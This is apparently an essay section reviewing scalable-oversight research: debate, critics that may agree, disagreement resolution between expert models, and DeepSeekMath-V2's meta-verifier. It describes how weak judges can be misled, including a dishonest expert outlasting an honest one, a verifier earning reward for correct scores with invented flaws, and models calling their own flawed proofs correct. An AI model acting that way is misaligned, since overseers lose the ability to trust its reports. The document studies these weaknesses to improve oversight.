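In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success and one failure. In the success, a program receives a number of points and a total. It must arrange the points in a tree diagram so that counting each point together with everything below it, and adding up these counts, gives the total. If no such tree exists, it must report that. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program refused only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge reworked the sample cases from the problem and accepted the program. With a critic, who pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the program failed, and rejected it.

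In the second example, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Both critics made a specific objection that the judge could have checked in a minute, but only the judge in the first example checked it.

The benefit also depends on how badly the judge does alone. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with a stronger one, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. When they kept the original judge but simplified its instructions, the lead fell to 7.3, and they treat this as the more reliable estimate. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance. In each case, judges got better at assessing solutions without a critic, while their results after debates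 hardly changed. Some of the original lead therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at working alone. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about when critics help.

### Experts who may change their minds

A critic who may agree still has to pick a side and keep to it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let both models switch sides. They tested two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on hard multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. Each expert first answered alone. Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two was right, which left 620. Each deliberation then went as follows:

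1. Each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every point on which they conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each, or that neither is convincing.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasons, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model confirms or overrules the agreed answer, or decides between the two if the experts still disagree.

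In the debates, by contrast, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In a third condition, double consultancy, each expert argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The last column shows how often the better of the two experts was right before any discussion.

| Experts | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
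|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, benchmark and judge. It also did better in 11 of the 12 when Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions to make each expert right about half the time, so the result isn't just due to one expert being stronger.

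Debate was a weak baseline, however. Exactly one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%, slightly more than judges scored after debates. On average, reading two separate arguments worked better than reading a debate, and for GPT-4o and Claude it also worked better than disagreement resolution.

The average results include the judge's choices in deliberations that ended without agreement, but there were very few of these. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they made up 12 of 619 completed deliberations. The experiment therefore gives little information about what a judge should do in such cases.

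The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no influence on the other cases either, accepting 605 of the 607 answers on which the experts agreed. It therefore did little to verify the consensus, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as doing so. The results mostly measure how well two experts settle a question between themselves. For GPT-4o and Claude, the advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did about three points better after a debate.

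The comparison can't show how much the freedom to agree mattered, because the experts in disagreement resolution also had instructions to look for the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that their experts generally follow such instructions, and say that both protocols would be vulnerable to a dishonest model. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because a dishonest expert could hold its position until an honest one gave in, and the judge would then see two experts supporting the false answer.

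### Invented flaws

One reason to let a critic agree is that a critic who must oppose a right answer has to find some objection to it. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the experts had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. GPT-4o had to oppose a correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7, and complained that fractions made it needlessly complicated, which isn't a flaw. It also defended its own approach by claiming that 3 × 7 + 3 uses all four numbers, when it uses only three. Jiang and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, so the example shows only that it can happen.

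Critics who are free to agree invent flaws too, but the stronger ones rarely do. The next table, calculated from figures in Elasky and colleagues, compares the critics' stances with the truth.

| Critic | Right solutions it rejected | Wrong solutions it endorsed | Share of its objections that were to wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 1% | 22% | 97% |
| Opus 4.6, logic | 3% | 51% | 92% |
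| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 4% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16% | 37% | 67% |

Between 26% and 40% of the proposers' solutions were wrong. If a critic had to object to every solution, at most 40% of its objections would be to wrong solutions. For these critics, who were free to agree, the figure was 67% to 97%. A judge can therefore learn a good deal from the fact that such a critic objected, before reading its reasons.

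When critics did reject correct solutions to programming problems, they usually misdescribed what the program did. Qwen3.5-122B once skipped a line that updated a counter while working through a correct program, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. It repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed out the skipped line. Inventing a convincing flaw is harder with ARC puzzles, because the judge can compare any proposed rule with several worked examples. Even there, Opus 4.6 once worked out the correct grid, then objected to the proposer's identical grid because it misread a 6 as a 7.

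Judges can also invent flaws. The original instructions told the judge to test each solution independently and distrust the proposer's defence. With these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program that the proposer and critic both considered correct, citing a bug that the code specifically prevented. Removing the sceptical instructions improved its macro-F1 by about eight points when it had no critic, which is some evidence that pressure to find faults produces false ones. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, though partly because it then produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

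#### A second model that checks the objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with invented flaws while training a model to criticise mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a proof, lists any flaws and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal one. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier earned

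1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Suppose a proof has a small gap and deserves a score of 0.5. A verifier that misses the gap but objects to a correct step can still give the proof 0.5 and earn the full reward, because the reward formula depends only on the score and not on the reasons for it.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws alleged by the verifier exist and justify its score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. They then multiplied its rating by the verifier's earlier reward, so a verifier that gives the right score for an invented reason may receive no reward.

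Brandom and Williams argued on philosophical grounds that challengers should back up their challenges, and this reward puts that idea into practice. The verifier has to say what is wrong with a proof but doesn't have to write a correct one. Li and colleagues describe the method as similar to debate, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase could reflect criticism that earns higher ratings without being better. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

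Shao and colleagues later used the same rule to label new proofs without human help. The verifier examines each proof several times, and a criticism counts only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirm it. If enough confirmed criticisms support the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no criticism is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. The burden of proof is on the critic, so a flawed proof counts as correct if the verifier misses its errors every time. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgments, but give no figure.

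The method relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find, which seems reasonable for proofs. It helps less with an obfuscated argument, because the critic can't name a wrong step for the meta-verifier to check.

### Mistakes that both models make

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment missed flaws far more often than they invented them. Opus 4.6 endorsed about half of the wrong solutions it saw. The solutions it endorsed were right 74% of the time, only modestly better than the 61% rate for all its solutions, so its agreement was much weaker evidence than its objections.

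The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. The transcripts suggest, more specifically, that critics went wrong by accepting the proposer's way of looking at the problem, which they did in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where they endorsed a wrong solution. On the puzzles, for example, a critic might check that a grid followed the proposer's rule without asking whether the rule was right. Having the critic solve the problem before seeing the proposer's solution might reduce this, as might using a different model, but Elasky and colleagues tested neither.

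Shao and colleagues saw a similar weakness when one model had to write a proof and assess it in a single response. The model tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They improved its assessments by rewarding it for accurate self-criticism as well as for good proofs.

Jiang and colleagues left out every question that both experts got wrong, so their results don't cover mistakes that two experts share from the start. In ordinary use, the experts would agree on those wrong answers immediately, and the judge would have no disagreement to examine. But experts who started out disagreeing also often came to agree on a wrong answer, as they did in more than a third of the deliberations with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

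The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude had been right on 63.6% of these before the discussion, but judges were right on only about 38% afterwards. GPT-4o had evidently persuaded Claude to abandon many right answers. In a debate, Claude would have had to keep defending them. Judges did little better after debates on these questions, but they could still see the case for the right answer.

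The experts were usually highly confident even when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues treated low, medium and high confidence as probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, and averaged the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On wrong answers, an expert who always reported medium confidence would score 0.25, and one who always reported high confidence would score about 0.56. The actual scores were between 0.41 and 0.55. A judge who sees two confident experts agree therefore has little reason to look further.

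### Tasks without a reliable answer key

Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems so that they could check the judge's verdicts. They hope critics will also help with research proposals and other work that has no answer key, but they haven't tested this.

Even programming problems can have unreliable answer keys, which can make a judge seem less accurate than it is. In earlier debates on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the judge accepted 90% of solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only a solution. But when Elasky and colleagues went through the benchmark, an automated review found problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of the range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but the programs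 failed the test.

In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. They saw the same thing with olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they collected to rule out memorised answers. A critic who correctly objects to a nonsensical step in such a solution is marked wrong if the answer key contains only the final number. The researchers now plan to have judges assess individual steps against a marking scheme.

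Marking schemes work for proofs because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap. But if a critic tells the tenant that clause 15 of her lease overrides clause 14, a second model can confirm that the clauses are quoted accurately, yet may be no better than the critic at judging whether the objection is right.
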